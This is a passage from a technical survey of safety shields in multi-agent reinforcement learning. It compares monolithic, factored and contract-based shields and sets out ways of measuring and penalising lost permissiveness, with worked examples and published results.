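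Suppose one agent stands in the doorway, another stands directly behind it, and the border runs between the doorway and the room. The second agent could step into the doorway as the first enters the room. A monolithic shield would allow this, because it checks both moves together. But in a factored shield, the part covering the room might block the first agent, so the part covering the doorway blocks the second agent until the first has gone. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe this rule for a corridor of six cells with a border in the middle. Agents that travel in a queue lose time at every such border, and they give this delay as one reason why factored shields sometimes lead to worse policies.

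The design restricts agents in two other ways. Engineers compute each part for a fixed maximum number of agents, so a region that has reached its maximum has to turn away others even if there is room for them. The design also assumes that an agent can safely stay where it is. A vehicle that needs several steps to stop could not stop at the border when refused entry, so the shield would have to slow it down well in advance.

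Designers can reduce these losses by drawing borders where agents rarely meet, or by using larger regions, which take longer to compute. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues drew their borders by hand. The merging shields of Xiao, Lyu and Dolan have no fixed borders, but Brorholt and colleagues point out that these shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they do not guarantee safety indefinitely.

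### Splitting the requirement instead of the control

Building a shield in parts does not always make it less permissive. Suppose one agent sees the full state and must satisfy two safety properties. An engineer computes a maximally permissive shield for each property, M₁ with winning region W₁ and M₂ with winning region W₂, and lets the agent take only actions that both shields allow.

This combination allows every action that the monolithic shield M allows. If M allows an action, from every possible outcome the agent can still satisfy both properties forever. It can therefore satisfy each property separately, so every outcome lies in both W₁ and W₂, and M₁ and M₂ both allow the action.

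The combined shields may even allow unsafe actions. Suppose a robot in a corridor can stay back or step into a doorway from which it can't return. If it waits in the doorway, the door hits it, which violates the first property. If it goes on into the room, it drives onto a wet floor, which violates the second. Each shield allows the step into the doorway because the robot can still satisfy that shield's own property from there, but it can't satisfy both.

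| Position | M₁ allows | M₂ allows | Both allow | M allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | stay back, step forward | stay back, step forward | stay back, step forward | stay back |
| Doorway | enter | wait | nothing | outside the winning region |

Each shield allows a safe way to continue from the doorway, but the two ways are incompatible. Together, the shields let the robot step forward into a dead end.

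Solving one more safety game, in which every state outside W₁ ∩ W₂ counts as unsafe, fixes this. In the example, the computation removes the doorway because no action is left there, then blocks the step that leads to it, which gives exactly M. The new game discards nothing useful, because no strategy can enforce both properties at once from a state outside the intersection. A strategy that stays inside the intersection violates neither property, so every state in the new game's winning region is winning for both at once. *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games* (2016) proves that this procedure is exact for games split into any number of sub-games.

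The extra game is unnecessary if the two shields allow at least one action in common in every state of W₁ ∩ W₂. The agent can then stay in the intersection forever, and the combined shield is already M. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) proves a corresponding result for templates, that when the combined template has no conflicts, the winning region for both objectives together is exactly the intersection. When templates conflict, the algorithm of Anand and colleagues solves the games again on a restricted graph.

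So dividing the requirement removes no safe actions if one controller sees the full state and makes all the choices. But it may save less computing time than local shields do, because the final game again covers the joint state space.

### Promises between agents

A similar procedure can restore some of the actions that several independent agents lose. The engineer computes one agent's shield first, removes the actions it blocks from the model, and then computes the next agent's shield in the smaller model. The next shield can therefore assume that the first agent won't take those actions. For example, if agent 2's shield is computed first and makes it wait outside the room, agent 1's mask grows from {wait} to {wait, enter}.

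The local shields of Brorholt and colleagues for the platoon rely on such promises. The fixed order of the promises prevents circular reasoning, in which agent 1 enters because it assumes that agent 2 will wait, and agent 2 enters because it assumes the same of agent 1. Adalat and colleagues allow agents to rely on each other, but they certify all the promises together as one contract. Their method runs the fixed-point computation for a safety game with a stricter test. It keeps a state only if all agents can be given non-empty masks such that every combination of allowed actions leads to states that are also kept. Masks that let both agents enter would fail this test.

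Promises cannot restore every safe joint action, because the masks are still Cartesian. In the room example, the masks allow at most two of the n + 1 safe joint actions. They exclude the rest because the agents choose simultaneously. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (2023) studies two players who take turns. In that setting, promises for a safety property only have to rule out moves that leave the cooperative winning region, the set of states from which the players can stay safe by working together. If the agents outside the room chose one after another and saw the earlier choices, they too could keep all n + 1 outcomes.

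When agents choose simultaneously and each knows the full state, some set of masks still preserves the best safe policy. In the cooperative problems that Adalat and colleagues study, there is always a best policy that picks a single joint action in each state, and masks can allow only that action. But the designer does not know the best policy in advance.

Adalat and colleagues therefore certify a library of contracts before training and let a learning algorithm choose among them according to the reward they bring. For example, one contract can give priority to agent 1 and another can give it to agent 2. The agents switch contracts only between episodes, because the safety proof covers a whole episode under one contract. Finding contracts takes some searching because most candidates fail certification. In a grid task where agents connect to targets, 81 of 4,097 candidates passed, and in a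 warehouse task 16 of 1,369 did.

### When independent masks cannot work at all

Adalat and colleagues found that the safety specification admits no "factorised" shield, their term for a set of unilateral masks, in three of their six test environments. In each of these three, an agent's safety depends on something only a teammate can provide.

- **Connector:** Each agent has a reserved route across a grid, and the others must keep it clear. The owner of a route has no action that forces a teammate off it, so no mask for the owner can guarantee the rule.
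- **Warehouse:** An unloaded robot must not stay in the way of one that carries a requested shelf. Whether it does depends on both robots' moves in the same step, and in some states no move by the unloaded robot is safe against every move by the other.
- **Pressure Plate:** Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through. Until someone reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back. A holder could step off its plate at any time, so the runner cannot guarantee this alone.

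For Pressure Plate, Adalat and colleagues gave the ordinary shields a stricter rule that keeps the runner out of the doors and everything beyond them. The rule is safe, but it also keeps the runner from reaching the goal. If the agents holding the plates are guaranteed to stay on them until the team reaches the goal, the shield can let the runner through.

The room example has the same problem if exactly one agent must enter at each step. Waiting is unsafe if everyone else waits, and entering is unsafe if anyone else enters, so every unilateral mask is empty. A monolithic shield allows n joint actions. The decomposition algorithm would keep one of them as a fixed script, which works because the agents agree on it beforehand.

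Agreement may not be enough if the agents also cannot observe enough of the state. In the example where two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in the other, suppose that neither can tell the states apart. No joint action is safe in both states, so no masks based only on the current observation can be safe in both. The agents then need to communicate or to remember something that distinguishes the states.

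## Counting allowed actions, policies and interventions

Researchers have measured permissiveness by counting the actions a shield allows, the policies it leaves unchanged, or the times it intervenes while a system runs. These counts can give very different results for the same shield. Some pairs of shields can be ranked without using these counts.

### Comparing shields by inclusion

Let A(s) and B(s) be the sets of joint actions that shields A and B allow in state s. Shield A is at least as permissive as shield B if A(s) contains B(s) in every state. This comparison requires no judgement about which actions matter or how often agents need them.

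Melcer and colleagues compare whole runs instead of single states. They call a shield maximally permissive if no other shield allows every sequence of observations and joint actions that it allows, plus at least one more. Under this definition, a shield's rules for states that the agents can never reach don't affect whether it is maximally permissive.

Inclusion cannot rank two shields if each allows something that the other blocks. This is true of any two of the priority shields for the agents outside the room, and of any two of the saturated shields that Heck and colleagues describe.

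Inclusion also doesn't measure how much two shields differ. M includes every safe composed shield, whether it has lost one joint action or nearly all of them.

### Joint actions per state

To get a number, Melcer and colleagues averaged the number of allowed joint actions over the states of the shield:

mean allowed joint actions = (1/|G|) × Σ |C(g)|, summed over all g in G

Here G is the set of shield states, and C(g) is the set of joint actions that the shield allows in state g. Their two agents have five actions each, so the mean number of allowed joint actions ranges from 1, when the shield allows only one per state, to 25, when it allows all of them. On their grid maps, decentralising the shield lowered the mean from 23.30 to 22.07. The calculation takes one pass through the finished shield and needs no training. Melcer and colleagues suggest developing more measures of this kind and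 using them to guide the arbitrary choices in their decomposition algorithm.

A small drop in the mean number of allowed joint actions per state can result from a large loss in a few states. If the mean falls by 1.2, every state may have lost about one joint action, or one state in ten may have lost 12 and the others none. Decomposition tends to produce uneven losses because the decentralised shields are more conservative where agents are close together.

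The mean also depends on how the synthesis tool represents the shield. Suppose a shield has two states, one with 25 allowed joint actions and one with 5, so the mean is 15. If the tool represents the second state as three identical states, the mean falls to 10, although the agents can do exactly what they could before. Merging duplicate states before averaging, as Melcer and colleagues did, prevents this. The mean also gives every joint action the same weight, whether or not it is useful, which penalties for blocked actions can address.

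### The size of each agent's mask

Adalat and colleagues define a measure for one agent i in one state, which they call cardinality permissiveness:

ρᵢ = (number of actions in agent i's mask) / (number of actions available to agent i)

A ratio of 1 means that the shield removes none of the agent's actions. The ratio shows which agents lose actions when the shield is split into parts, and it can be compared across agents with different numbers of actions. But it does not show how many safe combinations of actions remain.

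Suppose ten agents stand outside the room and agent 1 has priority. Its ratio is 1, and each of the other nine, which can only wait, has a ratio of 0.5. The average is (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55 percent. Yet only 2 of the 11 safe joint actions survive, or 18 percent. With more agents, the average ratio approaches 50 percent, while the share of safe joint actions approaches zero:

| Agents | Average ratio per agent | Safe joint actions kept |
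|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 10 | 55% | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| 100 | 50.5% | 2 of 101 (2%) |

The two figures differ because the number of joint actions is the product of the agents' individual action counts. Multiplying the ten agents' ratios gives 1 × 0.5⁹ = 2/1,024, the share of all joint actions that the masks allow. This overstates the loss, since most of the 1,024 joint actions are unsafe. Dividing this share by the share that M allows, 11/1,024, gives the 18 percent.

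M has no such ratio because it has no masks. Masks that allow each agent every action that occurs in some safe joint action would make all ten ratios 100 percent, but they would also allow 1,013 unsafe joint actions.

Whether an algorithm adds or multiplies the mask sizes affects which shield it selects. When several sets of masks are safe, the method of Adalat and colleagues selects the set with the largest total number of individual actions, and uses the number of joint actions only to break ties. It would select masks of 6 actions and 1 action, which total 7 individual actions and allow 6 joint actions, over two masks of 3 actions each, which total 6 individual actions and allow 9 joint actions.

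Adalat and colleagues warn that designers should not maximise cardinality permissiveness. A large mask can allow many low-value actions while excluding the coordinated behaviour that earns the most reward. A stricter shield can also make useful coordination easier to learn.

### Policies that a shield leaves unchanged

Heck and colleagues measure permissiveness by the set of policies that a shield never changes. If T(π) is the policy that results when policy π runs under the shield, this set is:

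Allow = {π : T(π) = π}

Two shields can allow the same policies and still behave differently, because they may replace a blocked action with different alternatives. For example, one might brake where the other swerves. They are equally permissive by this definition, which depends only on what a shield blocks and not on the action it substitutes.

Policies can be counted if they are deterministic and depend only on the current state. Their number is the product of the numbers of allowed joint actions in all states. Suppose the ten agents visit five such rooms in turn and make one joint decision in each. M then allows 11⁵ = 161,051 policies, and a priority shield allows 2⁵ = 32, or 0.02 percent. The loss in each room is the same as before, but the share of policies that the priority shield allows shrinks with each added room, so it is of little use for comparing models of different sizes. If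 agents may randomise, there are infinitely many policies, and Heck and colleagues compare the sets by inclusion instead.

The set is more useful for checking whether a shield allows a particular policy. Adalat and colleagues call a joint policy compatible with a contract if the masks allow every joint action it might take in the states it can reach. They prove that if one contract in their library is compatible with a best safe policy, the best return across the library equals the best safe return. This can hold even if every mask allows only one action. With five actions available to each agent, cardinality permissiveness would then be 20 percent, but the team could still achieve the best safe return.

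### Choices that pass the shield during a run

In their experiments, Heck and colleagues used a measure that is easier to compute, the average share of an agent's choices that the shield left unchanged over the first 50 steps. For most shields, they calculated this share by running model-checking software on a probabilistic model of the agent and shield together. For the optimistic shield and the one they updated online, they estimated it from three simulations of a million steps each.

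The experiments used four models: a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a power-management problem, and two drone-delivery grids, the larger with about 87,000 states. Each model had three agents. The greedy agent pursued reward without regard for safety, the timid agent had learned from modified rewards to prefer safe choices, and the random agent chose uniformly among the available actions.

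The results for the larger drone grid, with an accepted disaster probability of 0.2, were as follows:

| Agent | Classical shield | Shield updated online | Shield built from logs | Optimistic shield (not safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 16.0% | 73.3% | 74.3% | 96.7% |
| Random | 76.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 100% |
| Timid | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 100% |

The classical shield, which accepts no avoidable risk, is the same in all three rows. Its score ranges from 16.0 to 98.7 percent only because the agents propose different actions.

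For the greedy agent, the shields Heck and colleagues built step by step are far more permissive than the classical shield and keep the risk within the limit. The optimistic shield allows still more, but the greedy agent's probability of disaster is then 0.586. In the corridor, at a threshold of 0.2, the classical shield allowed 2 percent of the greedy agent's choices, while the shield built from logs allowed 96.8 percent.

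These gains arise partly because each shield was fitted to the agent it was tested with. The shield built from logs used a million steps from that agent, and the online shield adapts to the agent it protects. The figures therefore show how well a shield can fit a known agent, but not how much freedom it would leave a different one.

Memory also affected the scores. For the greedy agent on the larger drone grid, a memoryless shield, which considers only the current state, allowed 16.0 percent of choices, no more than the classical shield. In the power-management problem, however, a memoryless shield allowed every choice of the random agent at the threshold of 0.2, while the shield with memory allowed 84.1 percent. If a memoryless shield allows a choice in a state, it allows that choice after every history, so it needs less data to become permissive.

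### Interventions

The reverse approach is to count how often a shield replaces an action. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) used this count to compare two tools that build shields for single systems, such as a quadcopter or a pole balanced on a cart. The older tool, VRL, predicts the next state and tests it with a polynomial formula. Their tool, Aegis, compares the neural network's command with that of a simple controller already verified as safe. If the two commands differ by more than a fixed threshold, the shield uses the simple controller's command.

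A comparison of Aegis and VRL shields ran each of eight systems 1,000 times, with 5,000 steps per run. Both tools prevented all violations. The Aegis shields intervened 313 times per system on average and the VRL shields 473 times. (A summary in the paper gives 384 for Aegis, but the eight results average 313.) Over the five million steps per system, both left more than 99.99 percent of commands unchanged on average. The neural networks had already learned to control these systems and violated safety in only 7.9 percent of runs without a shield, so such a test rarely reaches the situations where a shield's limits matter.

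Shi and colleagues also measured the share of necessary interventions:

share = (interventions that prevented a violation) / (all interventions)

The reported average share is 10.2 percent higher for Aegis. The tool uses this share to set its threshold, searching for a value that gives no violations and as few unnecessary interventions as possible.

Intervention counts are hard to interpret because an intervention changes everything that happens afterwards. Shi and colleagues explain that the new path may avoid one violation but lead to another that would not have occurred without the shield. In one of the pole-balancing systems, the network alone failed in 47 of 1,000 runs, but the Aegis shield intervened 1,133 times.

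The definition of "necessary" also doesn't suit shields that guard against the worst case. On a run where the robot's wheels would have gripped the ice, blocking its step forward from cell 2 counts as unnecessary, although no safe shield can allow that step. A better measure of the permissiveness lost by splitting a shield is the number of interventions in which the composed shield blocked a joint action that M would have allowed.

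### Three ways a count can mislead

An average over a composed shield's own states leaves out any states the shield has made unreachable. Adalat and colleagues, for instance, define each local shield only on its own winning region.

Averaging the number of allowed joint actions over only the states each shield keeps can make a composed shield look more permissive than M. Suppose M has ten states and allows 25 joint actions in eight of them and 5 in the other two, which are crowded. Its mean is 21. A composed shield keeps the agents out of the crowded states by blocking one joint action in each of two neighbouring states, so its mean over the eight remaining states is 24.75. A fair comparison covers all ten states. The composed shield keeps all the joint actions M allows in six states, 24 of 25 in two, and none in the two crowded states, an average of 79 percent.

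This omission can be serious, as in Pressure Plate, the task with two doors. On the near side, the stricter rule for the ordinary shields blocks only the runner's step into the first door, so the runner's average ratio is high. But that average leaves out the far side, including the goal.

A mean over states is another source of error because it gives each state the same weight, however often the agents visit it. Suppose a map has 100 states, and splitting the shield removes no safe joint actions in 99 of them but removes 9 of 11 at a single doorway. The mean loss over states is 0.8 percent, but if the agents spend a fifth of their time at the doorway, the loss weighted by visits is 16 percent. On the grid maps of Melcer and colleagues, the agents' task is to swap positions, so they may spend much more time close together than a mean over states implies.

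Weighting by visits can also mislead, because the shield influences where the agents go. Suppose shield A blocks an agent's first step into a narrow passage, and the agent spends the other 49 steps in an open area where nothing is blocked. A allows 98 percent of the agent's choices. Shield B allows everything that A allows and also the step into the passage, where it blocks about half of the agent's choices. B allows only about 51 percent overall, although it is the more permissive shield. The comparison should therefore use the same list of states for both shields, recorded from a single set of runs.

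Intervention counts also depend on the policy, and training can change them completely. If the ten agents outside the room choose at random, M intervenes in 98.9 percent of steps, because only 11 of the 1,024 joint actions are safe. A priority shield intervenes in 99.8 percent. If the agents then train with a penalty for blocked actions, the nine without priority learn to stop trying to enter, and the priority shield no longer intervenes. Intervention counts therefore give almost no information about the lost joint actions before training and none after it.

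How far agents adapt depends on the feedback the designer gives them about blocked actions. Melcer and colleagues subtract 10 from the reward for each blocked action. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents that received no such feedback failed to learn the safety constraints. Such agents would keep triggering interventions under any shield. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) accounts for this dependence by training agents with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for safety violations and counting later interventions separately for each penalty.

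### What to report

Where M can be computed, the most informative single figure is the share of M's joint actions that the composed shield keeps:

share kept = Σ w(s) × |C(s)| / |M(s)|, summed over the states that agents can reach under M

Here C(s) is the set of joint actions that the composed shield allows, and it counts as empty if the shield has made the state unreachable. The weights w(s) add up to 1. The share is worth reporting twice, once with equal weights and once with weights from runs of a named policy under M. The number of states that the composed shield excludes should appear beside it. An intervention count is a useful supplement if it comes with the policy, its training penalties and the number of interventions that M would not have made.

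Often M is not available. As *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) notes, designers usually do not compute the most permissive shield, because their abstraction leaves out some valid responses or because the computation of the winning region does not terminate. For a pure safety property, it is still possible to put limits on the share kept in a given state:

- **Lower limit:** divide by the number of all available joint actions. M cannot allow more than these, so the true share is at least this high.
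- **Upper limit:** build several safe composed shields and divide by the number of joint actions that at least one of them allows. M allows all of these and perhaps more, so the true share is at most this high.

For one priority shield and ten agents, the lower limit is 2/1,024, or 0.2 percent. Combining all ten priority shields gives exactly the 11 safe joint actions, so the upper limit equals the true value, 18 percent. The upper limit will be less exact in larger systems, because a few composed shields may miss many of the joint actions that M allows.

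Another option is to compute M for a smaller version of the system, such as the three-car platoon with gaps of up to 50 metres, and measure the loss there. The result applies only to the smaller version, and the loss may grow with the number of agents, as it does outside the room.

When the safety property permits some probability of failure, the optimistic shield can serve as the denominator. Dividing by it overstates the loss, so the result is only a lower bound on the share kept and may be well below the true share. In the power-management problem of Heck and colleagues, the optimistic shield allowed every choice of all three agents at every threshold, so dividing by it would be the same as dividing by the number of choices the agents made.

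## Penalties for blocked actions

Counting allowed actions gives each one the same weight. With penalties, the designer instead assigns a number to each action in each state, and a multi-strategy incurs that number whenever it blocks the action. The task is then to find a multi-strategy with the lowest penalty among those that meet the requirement. Penalties give a score even to shields that cannot be ranked by inclusion. They only measure the shield, unlike the negative rewards that some designers give a learner for trying blocked actions.

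### Adding up penalties on the way to a goal

Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Permissivity in Finite Games*, introduced penalties for games in which a controller must reach a goal. The controller and its opponent take turns, and every edge of the game graph has a weight. In each of the controller's states, the multi-strategy incurs the total weight of the edges it blocks there. These amounts add up along a run, and the worst run determines the score:

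penalty(σ) = the largest total weight that σ blocks along any run it allows

One of their examples has four states, a, b, c and d:

- At b, the controller has to block an edge to a losing state, which costs 6.
- At d, it can go straight to the goal or to b. Blocking the edge to b costs 2, while leaving it open could lead to the penalty of 6 at b. The best penalty from d is therefore 2.
- At a, edges lead to b, c and d. Allowing only d costs 5 for the edge to b, 1 for the edge to c and 2 later at d, or 8 in total. Allowing both b and d costs 1 for the edge to c and at most 6 afterwards, or 7 in total.

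The multi-strategy with the lowest penalty leaves open a route that leads to a high penalty later, because blocking it now would add an even higher one. It could also allow c for a while, since c leads back to a without adding to the penalty, but it could not allow c forever, for the same reason that the robot at the door cannot wait forever.

A state with k outgoing edges has 2ᵏ − 1 sets of allowed edges, but the algorithm compares only k of them. It sorts the successors by the best penalty achievable from each, lowest first. If a set allows a successor with penalty 6, adding one with penalty 2 does not change the worst case and removes the weight of one blocked edge from the total. The best set therefore consists of the first j successors in the list, for some j from 1 to k. The algorithm repeats this comparison for wins within one step, two steps and so on, up to the number of states.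 It runs in polynomial time, and an optimal memoryless multi-strategy exists wherever the controller can win.

If penalties are discounted or averaged over the run, however, an optimal multi-strategy may not exist, or may need memory. Suppose that blocking "wait" at the door has a penalty of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. A multi-strategy that allows n waits has a penalty of 0.9ⁿ, so each extra wait lowers the penalty, but waiting forever misses the goal. Bouyer and colleagues show that the controller can get arbitrarily close to the best discounted value by following one memoryless multi-strategy for long enough and then switching to another that reaches the goal. Deciding whether a given penalty is achievable is in NP ∩ coNP, so both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time.

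### Averaging over an endless run

A shield may have to run indefinitely, so its total penalty can be infinite. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) therefore studies the long-run average penalty per step, again for the worst run that the multi-strategy allows. A run that violates the parity condition has an infinite penalty.

In these games an optimal multi-strategy always exists, but it may need unlimited memory. Suppose the robot has to go through the door infinitely often and returns to it one step after each time it goes through. If a multi-strategy allows k waits per visit, then in the worst run it blocks waiting once every k + 2 steps, so the average penalty is 1/(k + 2). If each visit allows one more wait than the last, the average falls to 0, but the robot has to count more waits each time. With a fixed amount of memory, it can only count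 up to some largest number of waits, so the average stays above 0.

Deciding whether a given average is achievable is again in NP ∩ coNP. The proof avoids listing every set of edges by having the controller decide on one edge at a time. After each edge that the controller allows, the opponent says whether it would like to take it, and the play follows the last edge the opponent wanted. The number of states in this larger game is polynomial in the size of the original. A separate algorithm computes the optimal penalties in time proportional to

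|Q|ᵈ⁺³ × |E| × W

where Q is the set of states, E the set of edges, d the number of different parity numbers and W the largest weight. For a safety property, once the game is restricted to the winning region, d is 1. The bound is then polynomial in the size of the game if all weights are 1, but it still grows with the fourth power of the number of states.

### Penalties in systems with probabilities

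Dräger and colleagues applied penalties to stochastic games, in which an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. The requirement may limit the probability of reaching certain states, such as unsafe ones, or the expected total reward. A multi-strategy is sound if the requirement holds for every way of choosing among the allowed actions, whatever the environment does. They considered only memoryless multi-strategies.

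Let ψ(s, a) be the penalty for blocking action a in state s. The local penalty of a state is the sum of ψ(s, a) over the actions blocked there. Dräger and colleagues combine local penalties in two ways:

- **Static penalty:** the sum of the local penalties over all states of the model, each counted once.
- **Dynamic penalty:** the expected sum of local penalties along a run, for the worst choices that the multi-strategy and the game permit.

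A multi-strategy might block just one action, with penalty 1, in a state that a run reaches with probability at most 0.01 and never visits more than once. Its static penalty is then 1, but its dynamic penalty is at most 0.01.

Penalties can also single out one shield when a probability threshold leaves many maximal ones. In the example of Heck and colleagues, a shield can allow the fatal action in s₁ or s₂, but not in both. If the penalty for blocking it is 1 in s₁ and 2 in s₂, the best multi-strategy blocks it in s₁. If the two penalties are swapped, the best multi-strategy blocks it in s₂ instead.

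A randomised multi-strategy draws the set of allowed actions at random. In one example, an agent chooses once between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0, and its expected reward must be at least 0.5. Blocking the second action carries a penalty of 1. A deterministic multi-strategy must always block it, but a randomised one can block it half the time, which lowers the expected penalty to 0.5.

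An optimal deterministic multi-strategy exists whenever a sound one does, because there are only finitely many deterministic multi-strategies. Randomised multi-strategies with static penalties may have no optimum. At the door, blocking "wait" with any probability ε above 0 gets the robot through with probability 1, and the static penalty is ε. Reducing ε always lowers this penalty, but ε = 0 would let the robot wait forever. The dynamic penalty is 1 for every ε above 0, because a robot that waits whenever it can stays at the door for 1/ε steps on average and incurs a penalty of ε at each step. Dräger and colleagues leave open whether an optimum always exists for randomised multi-strategies with dynamic penalties.

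All four combinations are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known for any of them. The proof encodes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, with penalties as the weights and rewards as the values. Deciding whether a given penalty is achievable is in NP for deterministic multi-strategies and in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, for randomised ones.

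### The linear program

Dräger and colleagues find the best deterministic multi-strategy with a mixed integer linear program. This is a problem of minimising a linear expression under linear constraints, where some variables may take only whole values. For the version with static penalties, suppose the expected total reward has to be at least b. They first rescale the rewards so that the expected total is always below 1, and the penalties so that each non-zero one is at least 1. The program has five kinds of variables:

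| Variable | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| y(s, a) | 0 or 1 | 1 if the multi-strategy allows action a in state s |
| x(s) | 0 to 1 | expected reward guaranteed from s |
| α(s) | 0 or 1 | 1 if x(s) is above 0 |
| β(s, a, t) | 0 or 1 | marks t as the chosen successor of action a in s |
| γ(s) | 0 to 1 | rank of s, used to rule out loops without reward |

The solver minimises

Σ ψ(s, a) × (1 − y(s, a)) − x(s₀)

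where the sum covers all actions in the controller's states and s₀ is the initial state. The last term breaks ties between multi-strategies with equal penalties in favour of the higher guaranteed reward. The constraints are as follows:

- **Requirement:** x(s₀) ≥ b.
- **No empty sets:** the values y(s, a) in each of the controller's states add up to at least 1.
- **Controller's actions:** x(s) ≤ r(s, a) + Σ P(t | s, a) × x(t) + (1 − y(s, a)), where r(s, a) is the reward and the sum covers all successors t. If the action is allowed, the last term is 0, and x(s) cannot exceed what the action guarantees. If the action is blocked, the right-hand side is at least 1, and the constraint has no effect.
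- **Environment's actions:** the same constraint without the last term, since the multi-strategy cannot block them.
- **Ranks:** x(s) ≤ α(s), y(s, a) = 1 − α(s) + Σ β(s, a, t), and γ(t) < γ(s) + (1 − β(s, a, t)) + r(s, a). For the environment's actions, y(s, a) is always 1.

The door example shows why the program needs ranks. Waiting gives no reward and leads back to the door, so the constraint for "wait" is x(door) ≤ x(door), which always holds. Without ranks, the solver could allow unlimited waiting and still count the reward for going through the door. The last group of constraints requires every allowed action in a state with positive x to have a marked successor. If the action gives no reward, this successor must have a lower rank than the current state. The only successor of "wait" is the door itself, which cannot have a lower rank than itself, so the solver has to block waiting.

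For dynamic penalties, the program also has a variable ℓ(s) for the local penalty and z(s) for the worst expected penalty from s onwards. The solver minimises z(s₀), and each of the controller's actions adds a constraint:

z(s) ≥ ℓ(s) + Σ P(t | s, a) × z(t) − c × (1 − y(s, a))

The constant c is large enough that the constraint has no effect for blocked actions. The constraint for the environment's states is similar but omits ℓ(s) and c. If a sound strategy exists but this program has no solution, every sound deterministic multi-strategy has an infinite penalty.

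Randomised multi-strategies do not fit into a linear program directly, because the constraints would multiply unknown probabilities by unknown rewards. Dräger and colleagues therefore restrict the probabilities to multiples of 1/M and add game states that represent the random draw. They prove that two sets of actions per state are enough, and that a large enough M brings the penalty as close to the best value as desired.

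### Sizes and solving times

Dräger and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of model. The table gives the largest version of each, the time for computing a single strategy, and the time for computing the best deterministic multi-strategy with the solver Gurobi:

| Model | States | Single strategy | Best multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing services on cloud machines | 34,953 | 0.10 s | 4.73 s |
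| Choosing data sources for a phone app | 23,137 | 0.93 s | 47.62 s |
| Managing local energy use (deviation limit 0.1) | 62,245 | 5.64 s | 19.40 s |
| Investing in a hostile market | 21,593 | 2.20 s | 208.95 s |
| Forming teams of agents | 96,666 | 0.83 s | 3.84 s |
| Reaching consensus in a sensor network | 1,240 | 0.05 s | 1.65 s |

Solving time depends only partly on the number of states. The investor model took over 50 times as long as the team model, although it has less than a quarter of the states. Each action in a controller's state adds an integer variable, and these variables are the hardest part of the problem. Another solver, CPLEX, needed 184.50 seconds for the team model and did not finish the investor model within five minutes. It also sometimes wrongly reported a multi-strategy as optimal. Both solvers produce a series of sound and increasingly permissive multi-strategies,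 so a designer can stop early and use the best one found.

In the energy model, the multi-strategy limits the probability that a household deviates from a protocol that spreads out demand. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the lowest penalty from 52 to 186. In the investor model, the multi-strategy had to secure 90 percent of the highest possible expected profit. It needed to block only one action, and the investor could act freely after buying shares immediately.

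Randomisation lowered the penalty in most of the models tested. For the sensor network, the penalty fell from 2 to 0.38 with a grid of M = 100. A finer grid should do at least as well, but with M = 200 the solver had only reached 1.9 at the five-minute time limit.

### Penalty against cost

A permissive multi-strategy may allow slow or expensive routes. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (Brihaye and Goeminne, 2023) gives every edge a cost for taking it and a penalty for blocking it. The controller must reach a target, and both amounts add up along the worst run.

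In one example, the lowest cost the controller can guarantee is 6, and the lowest penalty at that cost is 12. If the controller minimises the penalty first, the penalty falls to 2 but the guaranteed cost rises to 16. The two multi-strategies differ at a single state, where the lower-cost one blocks a detour and incurs a penalty of 10.

The designer can rank the two aims in advance or set a limit on each. If the aims are ranked, a memoryless multi-strategy is enough, and deciding whether a given pair of values is achievable is in NP. With two limits, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the controller may need memory because its best choice depends on how much of each limit it has already used. Computing the full list of best compromises takes exponential time.

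### The penalty of a split shield

Using penalties to measure a composed shield requires setting the penalty for blocking unsafe actions to 0. The definitions above penalize every blocked action, including unsafe ones that no safe shield can allow, so M can score worse than a useless shield. Suppose that, for the robot on the ice, the penalty for blocking "forward" is 1 in cell 1 and 5 in cell 2, with a discount factor of 0.9. Under M, a robot that moves back and forth between the two cells incurs 5 at every second step, or 4.5/(1 − 0.81) = 23.7 in total. A shield that allows only "back" keeps the robot in cell 1 and incurs 1 per step, or 10 in total. With the change, M always scores 0, and the penalty of a composed shield measures only what splitting has removed.

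Suppose the two agents outside the room choose at every step forever. Each blocked safe joint action costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. A penalty of p per step then adds up to

p + 0.9p + 0.81p + … = p/(1 − 0.9) = 10p

M allows all three safe joint actions and scores 0. Giving one agent priority blocks one of these actions per step, for a score of 10. Unilateral masks allow only (wait, wait), so they block the other two and score 20.

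With equal weights, it makes no difference which agent has priority. Now suppose that one agent's work in the room is three times as valuable, and that blocking its entry therefore costs 3:

| Cost of blocking agent 1's entry | Cost of blocking agent 2's entry | Agent 1 has priority | Agent 2 has priority | Both always wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
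| 1 | 3 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The best choice is to prioritize the agent whose entry has the higher weight. Counting joint actions does not distinguish between the two priority shields, because each allows two of the three.

A single total doesn't show how the loss is divided between the agents. If they take turns having priority, the score with equal weights is still 10, but 4.7 of it comes from one agent's blocked entries and 5.3 from the other's. This arrangement would meet a limit of 6 per agent, which neither fixed priority would.

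*Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games* (Goeminne and Monmege, 2024) uses separate limits of this kind. Each player has its own multi-strategy, and every combination of strategies the players may choose must be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Masks must meet a similar condition, except that every combination of allowed actions must satisfy a shared safety property instead of being an equilibrium. The games also differ in that players take turns and have separate goals.

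### Choosing the weights

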